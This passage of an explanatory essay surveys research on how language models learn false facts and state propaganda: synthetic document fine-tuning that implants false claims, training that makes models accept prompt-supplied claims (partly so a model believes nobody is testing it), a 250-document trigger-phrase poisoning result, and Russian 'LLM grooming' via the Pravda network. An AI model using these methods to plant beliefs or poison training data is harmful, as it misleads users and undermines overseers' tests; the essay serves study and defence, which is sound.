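On the main corpus, the three smaller models assigned less than half of the probability to correct solutions, even when the errors were random. Some of that shortfall is an artefact, because small models also assign probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in the corpus. For the largest of the four models, the correct solution's share would have been 77.6% instead of 59.0% if it had been compared only with the error in the corpus. Krestnikov points out that other research on contradictory data also relies on pairwise comparisons, so some of its results may be exaggerated in the same way.

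His remaining results come from a single-author preprint and mostly concern artificial mathematics. He makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger and learn from far more varied text.

### Implanting a false fact

Krestnikov's models were trained from scratch on contradictory data. A model already trained on a wide range of text should be harder to mislead, since a new falsehood may conflict with much of what it has learned. Researchers can test this with synthetic document fine-tuning, in which they generate thousands of documents that all presuppose a false claim and then train an already trained model on them.

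*Believe It or Not* used this method to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. For each claim, the researchers wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. Another model then expanded this description into 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages to keep Llama from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.

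One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A model might repeat this when asked about cakes without relying on it anywhere else, so the team measured the depth of belief in three ways.

1. *Generality* is whether the model uses the claim when nobody has mentioned it. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, to describe safety procedures in commercial kitchens, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run.
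2. *Robustness* is whether the model keeps to the claim under pressure. They told it that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns.
3. *Internal representation* is whether the claim looks like a true statement inside the model. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on ordinary true and false statements and then applied them to the implanted claim.

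Most of the implanted claims passed most of these tests. The models used the claims in practical tasks and in estimates several steps removed from them. They often defended the claims by citing details from the synthetic documents, and sometimes argued that the opposing model was wrong. The warning that they had learned something false reduced their belief only slightly.

The team also implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and encouraged it to look for contradictions with other information it had learned. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, did not consistently weaken the false beliefs. In one case, the model wrote that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F.

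### Which facts take hold

The claims fell into four groups, according to how strongly they conflicted with what the model already knew.

| Kind of claim | Example of a false claim | How well it took hold |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Well; probes could not tell it from true statements |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Well; probes missed three of the five tested |
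| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually well, but specially trained probes could detect it |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Unevenly; often gave way under scrutiny |

The model that learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could still identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. Because its answers depended on the question, neither "it believes the law" nor "it doesn't" describes the model adequately. The villager might similarly plan his meals by the ministry's figures, yet notice the error if asked to check the bulletin.

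The probe results in the table come from a stricter test on a smaller model. The team implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones together, and trained probes specifically to find the false ones. Ordinary probes had classified all but the most obvious falsehoods as true, and the facts they replaced as false. The stricter probes caught most of the falsehoods, but this doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them, because the synthetic documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up traces of that.

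The best predictor of whether the model would learn a false claim was the probability it assigned to that claim before training, when choosing between it and the true version. This probability explained around 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility were a weaker predictor. Claims that are more plausible to begin with need less evidence to become believable, as Bayes' rule would suggest.

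Belief typically began to appear after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. It grew stronger when the documents stated the claim clearly and agreed with the description of the invented world. Making the documents more realistic or attributing them to well-known people and institutions mattered much less. Varying the documents had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions but a large effect on how broadly it applied the claim. A model trained only on paraphrases of one description could repeat the claim but was less likely to apply it elsewhere.

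The team's other methods of changing a model's knowledge worked less well. One editing technique altered selected parts of a model to replace one stored fact with another. It could change a particular answer, but usually not the conclusions that should follow from it.

A ministry that wanted to mislead a model trained on a wide range of text would therefore be more likely to succeed by falsifying reports of a remote district's harvests than by falsifying the law of gravity. The model would have less contrary evidence about the harvests, and so would most of the people who asked it about them. The ministry would also want many different documents consistent with the false reports, such as mill records, recipes that assume plentiful flour, and obituaries of successful farmers.

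### False facts in the prompt

A false claim can also reach a model through its prompt, where the model can detect that someone supplied it. *Believe It or Not* used another model to write 20 prompts for each claim, all as persuasive as possible, and chose the best one. The tested model then applied the claim in its tasks and estimates, but often abandoned it when challenged.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, studied this difference in Qwen3-8B, a smaller model. When the model went along with a false claim in the prompt, it almost always said where the claim came from. In one test, it acted on the claim in 30% of its answers, but did so without naming the prompt as the source in only 8%. In this respect the model resembles a historian of propaganda, who can report the harvest figures a ministry published without believing them.

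Sutradhar and Roger wanted a model that would accept such claims as its own knowledge, which would be useful in safety tests, for example to convince a model that nobody is testing it. Synthetic document fine-tuning can do this, but it takes a new round of training for every set of claims. So they trained a single model on documents about many false claims, and before each document they placed a tag containing its claim. They also included some true claims so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood.

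They then put claims the model had never seen inside the tag. On simple questions, the share of answers that acted on a claim without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims, and to 86% after training on 10,000. The training had therefore taught the model to generally treat the tag's contents as true, in addition to any particular falsehoods.

When answering questions about the consequences of a false claim, a model given the claim in its prompt used most kinds of claim nearly as often as models that had learned the same claim from thousands of documents. It abandoned the claim more readily when a user asked whether it was sure and then insisted that authoritative sources contradicted it. It also did worse on claims about events after its original training data ended, which are among the easiest to implant through documents. Because it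 had no other information about these events, it tended to attribute the claim to the prompt.

A model could still internally represent a claim as false even if its answer doesn't mention the prompt. To check this, Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, which translates activity in a model's middle layers into words. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared while the model was answering. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false claim, but in the trained model, false claims inside the tag produced much the same readings as true ones.

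A second stage of training rewarded the model for acting on a claim without mentioning the prompt, and the results then matched those of document training on some of the tests. These scores are harder to interpret because the training rewarded the same behaviour that the tests measure. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that the model might only have learned not to mention its source. The new claims also came from the same generator as the training claims. On false claims from two public collections, belief again rose with the number of training claims, but to a lower level.

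Their comparison also revealed a side effect of implanting claims through documents. Models that had learned one false claim from thousands of documents became much worse at telling real things from famous fictional ones, such as Hogwarts, and from inventions, such as the Ondari River. The model with the tag kept most of this ability. The damage did not show up on three standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics, where all the models scored about as well as the original.

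## What does training on propaganda do?

Researchers planted the false claims in those experiments and knew what they were. Governments publish far more text than any research team, and some of it ends up in language models' training data.

A chatbot may answer a question the way a government would like for any of three reasons:

1. *Training text.* The model learned from a corpus that contained a lot of the government's writing, or little from its critics.
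2. *Developers' choices.* After the model had learned from the corpus, its developer trained it to give certain answers or to avoid certain subjects.
3. *Retrieval.* The chatbot searched the web when somebody asked the question, found the government's pages and summarised them.

If a chatbot puts the first harvest at 150 tonnes, it may have learned the figure from the ministry's bulletins, its developer may have rewarded that answer, or it may have looked the figure up on the ministry's website. The answer seldom shows which of these happened. The difference matters for correcting the error, because a developer can quickly block a website from search results but may have to retrain the model to undo what it learned from its corpus.

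### State media in the corpus

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough evidence about training text. It reports six studies, five of them about China. The team avoids the word "propaganda" because people use it as a political weapon, and writes "state-coordinated media" instead. For China, this meant 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

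The team first compared these articles with 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They counted two documents as a match if they shared so many five-word sequences that one had probably copied the other, or both had copied a third. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. Documents about football or the weather matched at about this rate. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the name.

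Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Other sites had copied the state's wording, so a developer who removed official sites from the corpus would miss most of these documents.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish what they train on, so the team looked for traces of state text in the companies' models. They gave five commercial models the first ten words of each of 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were especially typical of the state articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed typical phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. This is good evidence that the models had seen the phrases in training, but it doesn't show that the phrases changed the models' answers.

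Waight and colleagues gave further training to Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had been trained on very little Chinese text. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted articles in state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave every version the same English training in how to answer questions. The team asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China, and GPT-4o judged whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government. If the training had made no difference, GPT-4o would have picked the new version's answer about half the time. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, GPT-4o picked the new version's answer almost 80% of the time.

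The other two kinds of text also made the model more favourable, but by less. For example, when asked "Is China an autocracy?" after training on 64,000 documents, the version trained on web pages answered that China is an autocratic state, as the original model did, while the version trained on scripted news answered that China is not an autocracy but a democracy.

These percentages measure how often an answer was more favourable, so if every answer were only slightly more favourable, the score would be 100%. The experiment may also exaggerate the effect, because the model was trained on the state articles last, and models tend to retain their most recent training best. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles would be scattered among trillions of words of other text.

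### One question in two languages

The extra training changed Llama's answers most in Chinese. It had a weaker effect in languages that share some written characters with Chinese, such as Japanese, and some effect in English. If commercial models work the same way, their answers should be more favorable to the Chinese government when the questions are in Chinese.

The team asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that nobody could tell the original language, and asked nine research assistants to pick the more favourable answer in each pair. For questions about China, the assistants picked the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, they picked it 52.8% of the time, which is no different from guessing.

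When a language model judged the answers, the gap was larger in the bigger model from each company. The Chinese answer was more favourable 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. Greater size therefore did not reduce the effect of the state's text. Similarly, the larger image classifiers in Northcutt and colleagues' audit agreed more often with wrong labels. The pattern also held for questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

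The last study went beyond China and covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language, so that one government has a strong influence on what people write in that language. The team asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the local language. The less free a country's press, the more often the local-language answer was more favourable than the English one. For the countries with the freest press, the answers in the two languages were similar, or the local-language answers were slightly harsher.

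This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from the others in many ways. Waight and colleagues say that none of their studies is decisive alone and that each has more innocent explanations. People who write in Chinese might think better of China than people who write in English do, even without state influence. The experiment with Llama is partial evidence against this, since scripted news had more effect than ordinary Chinese web pages. But there is no Chinese web without state control, so nobody can train a commercial model on one and compare it with existing models.

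The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. The team reports that it replicated the phrase-completion, two-language and 37-country results with the newest models available when the paper came out.

### Favourable answers and false ones

The judges in these studies decided which answer was more favourable to a government, but did not check whether either was true. Suppose one model says that the district's third harvest was 50% larger than the second, and another says that the first harvest was 150 tonnes. Both answers please the ministry, but only the 150-tonne figure is false. A third model might say that the ministry lies about everything, which is unfavourable and also false.

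The comparison between languages has the same limit. If the Chinese answer is kinder than the English one, it may be too kind, the English one may be too harsh, or both may be accurate but mention different facts. The studies therefore show that state media can make a model's answers more favorable to the state, but they don't measure how many false beliefs about China the models picked up.

### What developers add

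Waight and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company that China's government can regulate directly. DeepSeek's answers were more favourable to China on 99% of the questions. Both models probably learned from a great deal of Chinese web text, so a gap this large suggests that the developer's choices matter as well. The comparison can't show how much they matter, because DeepSeek may have used a different corpus.

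Models that start from the same base give a cleaner comparison. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, tested four open models that different developers had adapted from one base model for different language communities. They asked the models in Ukrainian, Russian and English about ten disputed claims from Russia's war on Ukraine, such as the denial of the killings at Bucha. Unexpectedly, when the questions were in Russian, the model made for Ukrainians resisted the disinformation least, and the model made for Russian speakers rejected the claims most strongly.

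With only four models tested, this result could be peculiar to those models. It does show that a developer's intended audience is a poor predictor of a model's answers. One possible explanation is that adapting a model to Ukrainian mainly changes its answers in Ukrainian, just as the extra Chinese training mainly changed Llama's answers in Chinese.

### The Pravda network

Since 2022, the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, has republished material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin accounts in dozens of languages. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English sites had fewer than a thousand visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a campaign group, concluded that the articles were meant for machines to read, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". Another Russian contractor, the Social Design Agency, planned about 200,000 web pages for Germany,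 partly to "train" six AI platforms, according to Главком's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, a Ukrainian report on documents that Bloomberg obtained.

Whether it works is disputed. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and reported the results in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). It asked each chatbot about each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the claim, 48% refuted it and 18% did neither. Ukraine's president had not banned Donald Trump's social network, but six of the ten chatbots gave reasons when asked why he had.

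In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 cited a Pravda site. Most of those 34 warned that the claim was unverified or presented it as disputed. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using prompts meant to get around the chatbots' safeguards, and for treating chatbots as if they had endorsed claims they had flagged. Under its own rules, NewsGuard does count an answer as misinformation if it repeats a claim "only with a caveat urging caution".

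They also offer a different explanation, in which the chatbot cites a bad source because its search finds no better one, and nobody needs to have manipulated it. All 34 citations came in reply to narrow questions about details that hardly anyone except the Pravda sites had covered. Researchers call such gaps in reliable coverage data voids. The three prompts about well-known false claims, which reputable outlets had already debunked, produced none of the citations.

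The two explanations are compatible, and an article in Lawfare treats both as real. A network that publishes millions of articles a year will be the only source on many subjects, whether or not it intends to be. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced citations on all kinds of questions. But a citation shows what a chatbot found when it searched. A model that had absorbed the network's claims in training could repeat them without citing anything, so their test is weak evidence about the effect of the training text. NewsGuard's audit has the same problem. Only 56 of its 450 answers linked to the network, and the network copies its claims from other sites, so the remaining errors could have come from almost any source.

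Later audits support the view that data voids matter. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose claims that only Kremlin-aligned sites had covered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the claims in about 70% of their answers. Claude presented them as true in 20% of all its answers, and Mistral in 34%. When Mistral was asked eight times whether Russia had taken a certain Ukrainian village, its answers ranged from confirming the claim to reporting no evidence for it.

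When GDI blocked 191 suspect sites from Claude's searches, the number of answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number that agreed with the claim hardly differed between the two conditions (10 and 13 of 34). The sample is too small to prove anything, but the result is what we should expect if other pages had already copied the claim.

The figures vary with the questions asked. The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by one sanctioned Russian organisation. About one in six answers supported the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning where they came from, and 52% refuted them, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). When the German broadcaster NDR put 30 queries to chatbots, only two led to a citation of the Pravda network, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*.

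No one has a good estimate of how often ordinary users get such answers. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* puts the figure at 500,000 or more a month in the European Union. Researchers found Russian influence in about 18% of the answers to their own questions, and the estimate applies that share to everything people ask about Ukraine. The true share could be much lower if people mostly ask about well-covered events.

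These audits mainly concern retrieval. The best evidence so far on training text is *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of Common Crawl by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). The archive held 37 pages from the network's English site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, still a tiny share of an archive that collects about two billion pages a month. DFRLab could not test whether models had learned from these pages, because the training data for the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, ends in December 2023, before the network had published most of them.

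The study did find older Russian propaganda in Llama. Given the opening sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, Llama reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But Llama could not reproduce anything from another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Llama also could not reproduce text from some Chinese sites, because the text appeared only after a browser ran a program and the archive had saved empty pages.

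DFRLab nevertheless thinks the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models, and cites a 2025 experiment in which 250 documents were enough to compromise a model. The experiment trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is easier than changing a model's answers about a war that thousands of other pages describe.

Some developers already filter their data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose makers removed the Pravda sites and other domains under EU sanctions. They also filtered Russian-language pages on certain topics, regardless of who wrote them. Russian law suppresses dissenting opinions on these topics, so they reasoned that agreement among the remaining pages is not evidence of what people think. Like copies of one newspaper, such pages are not independent sources. The filter may also remove honest Russian writing on those subjects.

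### Children taught propaganda

Waight and colleagues could not compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one trained without state media. Economists have come closer to this comparison with people, because governments sometimes change what schools teach from one year to the next.

In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (2015), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth used surveys from 1996 and 2006 in which about 5,300 Germans answered questions about Jews. They counted people as committed anti-Semites if they gave extreme answers to a whole series of these questions. The share of committed anti-Semites was two to three times as high among Germans who had grown up under the Nazis as in the population as a whole. This group's average opinions were also more hostile, so the result doesn't depend on a few extremists. Old age can't explain the difference, because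 even older Germans were less anti-Semitic than those born in the 1930s.

The Germans surveyed had lived for half a century in a country whose schools and newspapers contradicted Nazi propaganda, but many still believed what they had learned as children. The surveys can't separate the effect of school lessons from that of the Hitler Youth, radio and film, since the same children were exposed to all of them.

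Indoctrination worked best where it agreed with what people already thought. Anti-Semitism increased most among people from districts that had voted for anti-Semitic parties before 1914. Similarly, the language models in *Believe It or Not* most readily learned the false claims to which they had already assigned a high probability. For a child, the earlier beliefs were presumably those of parents and neighbours, who could reinforce the teacher or contradict him.

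Davide Cantoni and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, studied a milder case, the new school textbooks that China introduced between 2004 and 2010. Government documents stated which attitudes the books should encourage. Because groups of provinces adopted the books in different years, students who entered secondary school a year apart in one province could have studied different books, while students of the same ages in another province had all studied the same ones. Comparing the differences between year groups across provinces separates the effect of the textbooks from that of age or home province.

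The team surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University. Those who had studied the new books had more trust in the government, were more likely to see China as democratic, and were more sceptical of free markets. The shifts were a fraction of a standard deviation, so the opinions of the two groups still overlapped heavily. Evidence that the books also changed students' behaviour was mixed.

These were some of the most able students in the country, and the new books still influenced them. They may have had more access to other sources than most people, though people under censorship may not use such access. Some might have given the answers they thought safe, but this would not easily explain the difference between the groups, because students who had used the old books had the same reason for caution.

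The Chinese textbooks mostly changed opinions, and a more positive opinion of a government, like the models' favourable answers, is not necessarily false. The Nazi curriculum, by contrast, taught falsehoods about Jews. Neither study measured how many factual errors the pupils learned.

### Propaganda without false statements

American tobacco companies used selective truth to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking, by publicising genuine research that happened to suit them. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a mathematical model of this strategy with three kinds of participant:

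1. Scientists test a new option that is in fact better than the old one. They report all their results honestly, but chance makes some results misleading.
2. Policy makers hear from some or all of the scientists. They start out thinking that the new option is probably not better, and revise this view as evidence arrives.
3. A propagandist sees every scientist's results, and passes on to the policy makers only those that favour the old option.

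A small example shows how well this can work. The district's old seed gives a good crop on half of all plots. A new seed does so on 60%, but the farmers don't know this and think it might be only 40%. Twelve research stations each try the new seed on ten plots. They get 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8 good crops, a total of 72 out of 120. The two poor results are not surprising, because even with the better seed, each station has a 17% chance of getting fewer than five good crops.

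The villager starts by giving the new seed a 25% chance of being the better one. Each good crop multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. The twelve reports together contain 24 more successes than failures, so reading them all would multiply his odds by about 17,000 and make him practically certain that the new seed was better.

The ministry, which sells the old seed, accurately reprints in full the two reports with 3 and 4 good crops and ignores the other ten reports. The villager now has evidence of 7 good crops and 13 failures, and his confidence in the new seed falls from 25% to 3%. If he also visits a typical station and sees six good crops out of ten, his confidence rises only to 6%.

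The ministry needs many small studies. With twelve trials of ten plots each, the chance that at least one will favour the old seed is 89%. If the stations combined the same 120 plots into four trials of 30, the chance would be about a third, and with a single trial of 120 it would be about 1%.

Removing all false statements from a corpus would leave both reprints in it. If every newspaper in the district carried them, and the other ten reports appeared only in the stations' own journals, a language model would learn mostly from the reprints. Reporting bias can have a similar effect even when editors are honest, if they find a failed crop more interesting than a good one.

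The villager could still reach the right conclusion if he knew how the ministry chose its reports. Suppose he learns that there were twelve trials, and that the ministry reprints every result below five and nothing else. The ten trials it didn't reprint must each have produced at least five good crops, which would be very unlikely if the new seed were worse. Once he takes this into account, the same two reprints multiply the odds in favour of the new seed by about 320, and his confidence in it rises from 25% to 99%. He can't do this calculation without knowing how many trials there were.

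## Can a learner become more accurate than its teachers?

A learner that matched the harvest bulletins perfectly was as wrong as the ministry. Yet students often outdo their teachers. Chess pupils beat their coaches, and Copernicus, who learned astronomy from books that put the Earth at the centre of the universe, concluded that the Earth orbits the Sun. Even without new observations, a learner can improve on what it was taught in two ways. It can average out mistakes that its teachers don't share, or use its own knowledge to correct their faulty lessons.

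### Averaging away mistakes

A program that learns chess by imitating weak players can become stronger than any of them, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues showed in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained small language models to predict the next move in records of online games. One model, trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, roughly the level of a casual beginner, reached a rating of about 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95% of the points.

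The gain came from how the model chose its moves. The model is trained to estimate how likely players of that level are to choose each move. If it picks moves with those probabilities, it plays like a typical beginner. Developers can instead lower the "temperature" T, where each probability is raised to the power 1/T and the results are rescaled to add up to one.

Suppose 40% of beginners find the best move in some position, and the rest split 30%, 20% and 10% among three worse moves. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the best move 40% of the time. This rises to 53% at a temperature of 0.5 and 95% at 0.1. Sampling at a low temperature is therefore close to taking a majority vote in each position. Beginners blunder often but in different ways, so the best move often gets the most votes.

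A low temperature favours the most common move, whether or not it is good. If 60% of beginners fall into the same trap and 40% avoid it, a model trained on their games falls into it 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.1. The teachers also have to differ enough for a vote to help. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to a lack of diversity in the games.

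In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this kind of improvement skill denoising and distinguish it from two others. In skill selection, each teacher is good at something different, and the learner follows each one where that teacher is competent. In skill generalization, the learner combines what several teachers know to answer questions none of them could. Using simulated experts who wrote from a network of linked facts, they found that several kinds of diversity in the data help a model surpass its sources.

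Neither selection nor generalization would correct the harvest figures. If everyone who writes about harvests copies the ministry, there is no better teacher to select. And when the villager combined the ministry's figure with his correct belief about rations, he reached another false conclusion.

### Knowing more than the labels

Suppose a teacher asks a good speller to sort words into two piles, without explaining the rule. The teacher has already sorted some examples, but he spells badly and has put three in ten of them in the wrong pile. The speller soon realises that the piles are for correct and misspelt words. She can then rely on her own spelling and sort the words more accurately than he did.

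Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model to stand in for the people.

1. They trained a small model, at about the level of GPT-2, on correct answers to a task.
2. The small model labelled new examples, making many mistakes.
3. They trained a much larger model, GPT-4, on those labels alone.
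4. For comparison, they trained the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for its performance.

They measured success by how much of the distance to the ceiling the student covered:

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on standard language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% of the gap when the training also rewarded it for keeping its own confident answers where they differed from the teacher's. Students seldom recovered more than a fifth when the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

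Those models are now old, but the explanation still applies. The student becomes more accurate than the labels because the labels activate knowledge it already has, and because the teacher's mistakes are hard for it to predict. Consistent mistakes are easier to predict, so the student may learn them. If the bad speller always swaps "ie" and "ei", the pupil may conclude that this is the rule he wants her to learn. Burns and colleagues warned that future models might become very good at predicting human errors, and so imitate them. They also pointed out that GPT-4 had probably learned much of what it knew from text by people who could already do these tasks.

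Shashwat Goel and colleagues followed this up in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and found that the student gained more when it and its teacher tended to make different mistakes. They also found that different models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models become more capable, which weakens the hope that one model will correct another.

If the pupil had learned to spell from her teacher's own handwritten books, she would have learned his spelling errors. Similarly, a large model whose whole corpus repeats the ministry's figures has no information it could use to correct a small model trained on the same figures. Rewarding the large model for confidence would make it surer of the ministry's figure of 150 tonnes. The guarantees for learning from random noise don't apply, because these errors are neither random nor independent.

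### Learning only from the past

Old books offer a natural test, because their writers were mostly honest but shared the errors of their time. A vintage model is a language model trained only on text from before a chosen date. If it could work out what its period had got wrong, it would be more accurate on those points than the writers it learned from.

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that instructing a model to behave as if its knowledge ended at an earlier date does not reliably remove what it learned about later periods. Further training on old books doesn't remove that knowledge either. In *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, De Bernardis (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model, on astronomy from before Copernicus. The training mainly changed how often the model wrote in the old manner. It wrote about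 epicycles and celestial spheres much more often, but the share of its answers in that manner that supported an Earth-centred universe stayed about the same.

Developers therefore train vintage models from scratch. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie in April 2026 with *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913. Almost 98% of that text came from books in Harvard's library. Michael Hla's GPT-1900 has 3.29 billion parameters and learned from about 22 billion tokens.

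All this text began on paper, and the programs that transcribe scanned pages make many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. The newest transcription programs are more accurate, but they contain language models that sometimes insert modern facts. These insertions are worse for a vintage model than garbled words, which only slow its learning, because they teach it facts from after its period.

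Developers next train the model to hold a conversation, usually with examples written by modern people or models. For Talkie, Levine and colleagues took examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Claude, a modern model, to judge Talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this changed its behaviour in anachronistic ways, and an earlier version talked in lists after this training.

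Luo and colleagues were stricter. Every answer that TypewriterLM learned to imitate had to consist of words from a passage published before 1913, plus a few common words such as "the" and "this". Modern models still helped write some of the questions and select the examples.

### Finding what leaked in

One test of whether later knowledge got into a vintage model measures how poorly the model predicts descriptions of events, given by its loss in bits per byte of text. Talkie's loss on nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times* rose for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise for vintage models with other cutoffs, while Llama 3.1, a modern model, showed none.

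A rise in a model's surprise at later events is weaker evidence of a clean cutoff than it looks, because surprise also depends partly on how much the corpus contains about each year. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports on a model of classical Chinese whose text stops at 1840. The model's surprise at events in histories compiled later rose gradually, and the rise began before 1840 because the court chronicles that dominate this part of its corpus end in 1820. Surprise also rose in models with other cutoffs, including one whose training collection contained the test text.

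In the other test, Luo and colleagues asked the model directly about 1,744 events from Wikipedia's timelines. In the table, the first figure in each pair includes only answers that gave the right year and some further correct information. The second also includes answers with correct information but the wrong year.

| Model (chat version) | Text ends | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
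|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |

The small number of leaks may understate how much these models have been exposed to later events, because the models recall little of anything. TypewriterLM gave correct information about only a fifth of the events its training data should have covered. If it recalls leaked events as readily as legitimate ones, its corpus contains about 3% of the later events. The share could be higher if most of those events appear only once or twice.

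The team traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals or other serials that started before 1913 and continued long afterwards. The library catalogue listed each series under its starting date, so the filter let the later volumes through. Talkie's filter also let some later material through. An earlier version of the model could describe Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, and the released model can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations.

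### What they get wrong

Despite those leaks, Talkie answered no when asked whether a second world war was coming. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* quotes the model's reason, that "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". The answer also included warnings about lingering hatreds in Europe and possible conflict between China and Japan, so it reproduced some of the worries of the time. In Talkie's forecast for 2026, steamships link London and New York in ten days.

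That forecast would have been out of date in 1930, when the fastest liners crossed the Atlantic in about five days. Talkie's answers often fit the middle of the nineteenth century better than its cutoff. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, a historian who tested it before release asked 100 copies what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. In another conversation, Talkie named Buchanan as the current president and predicted that Lincoln would succeed him. A book from 1860 doesn't become less prominent in the corpus because a later one has corrected it. A vintage model can therefore repeat errors that people had corrected before its cutoff, which makes it a poor guide to what people believed in a particular year.

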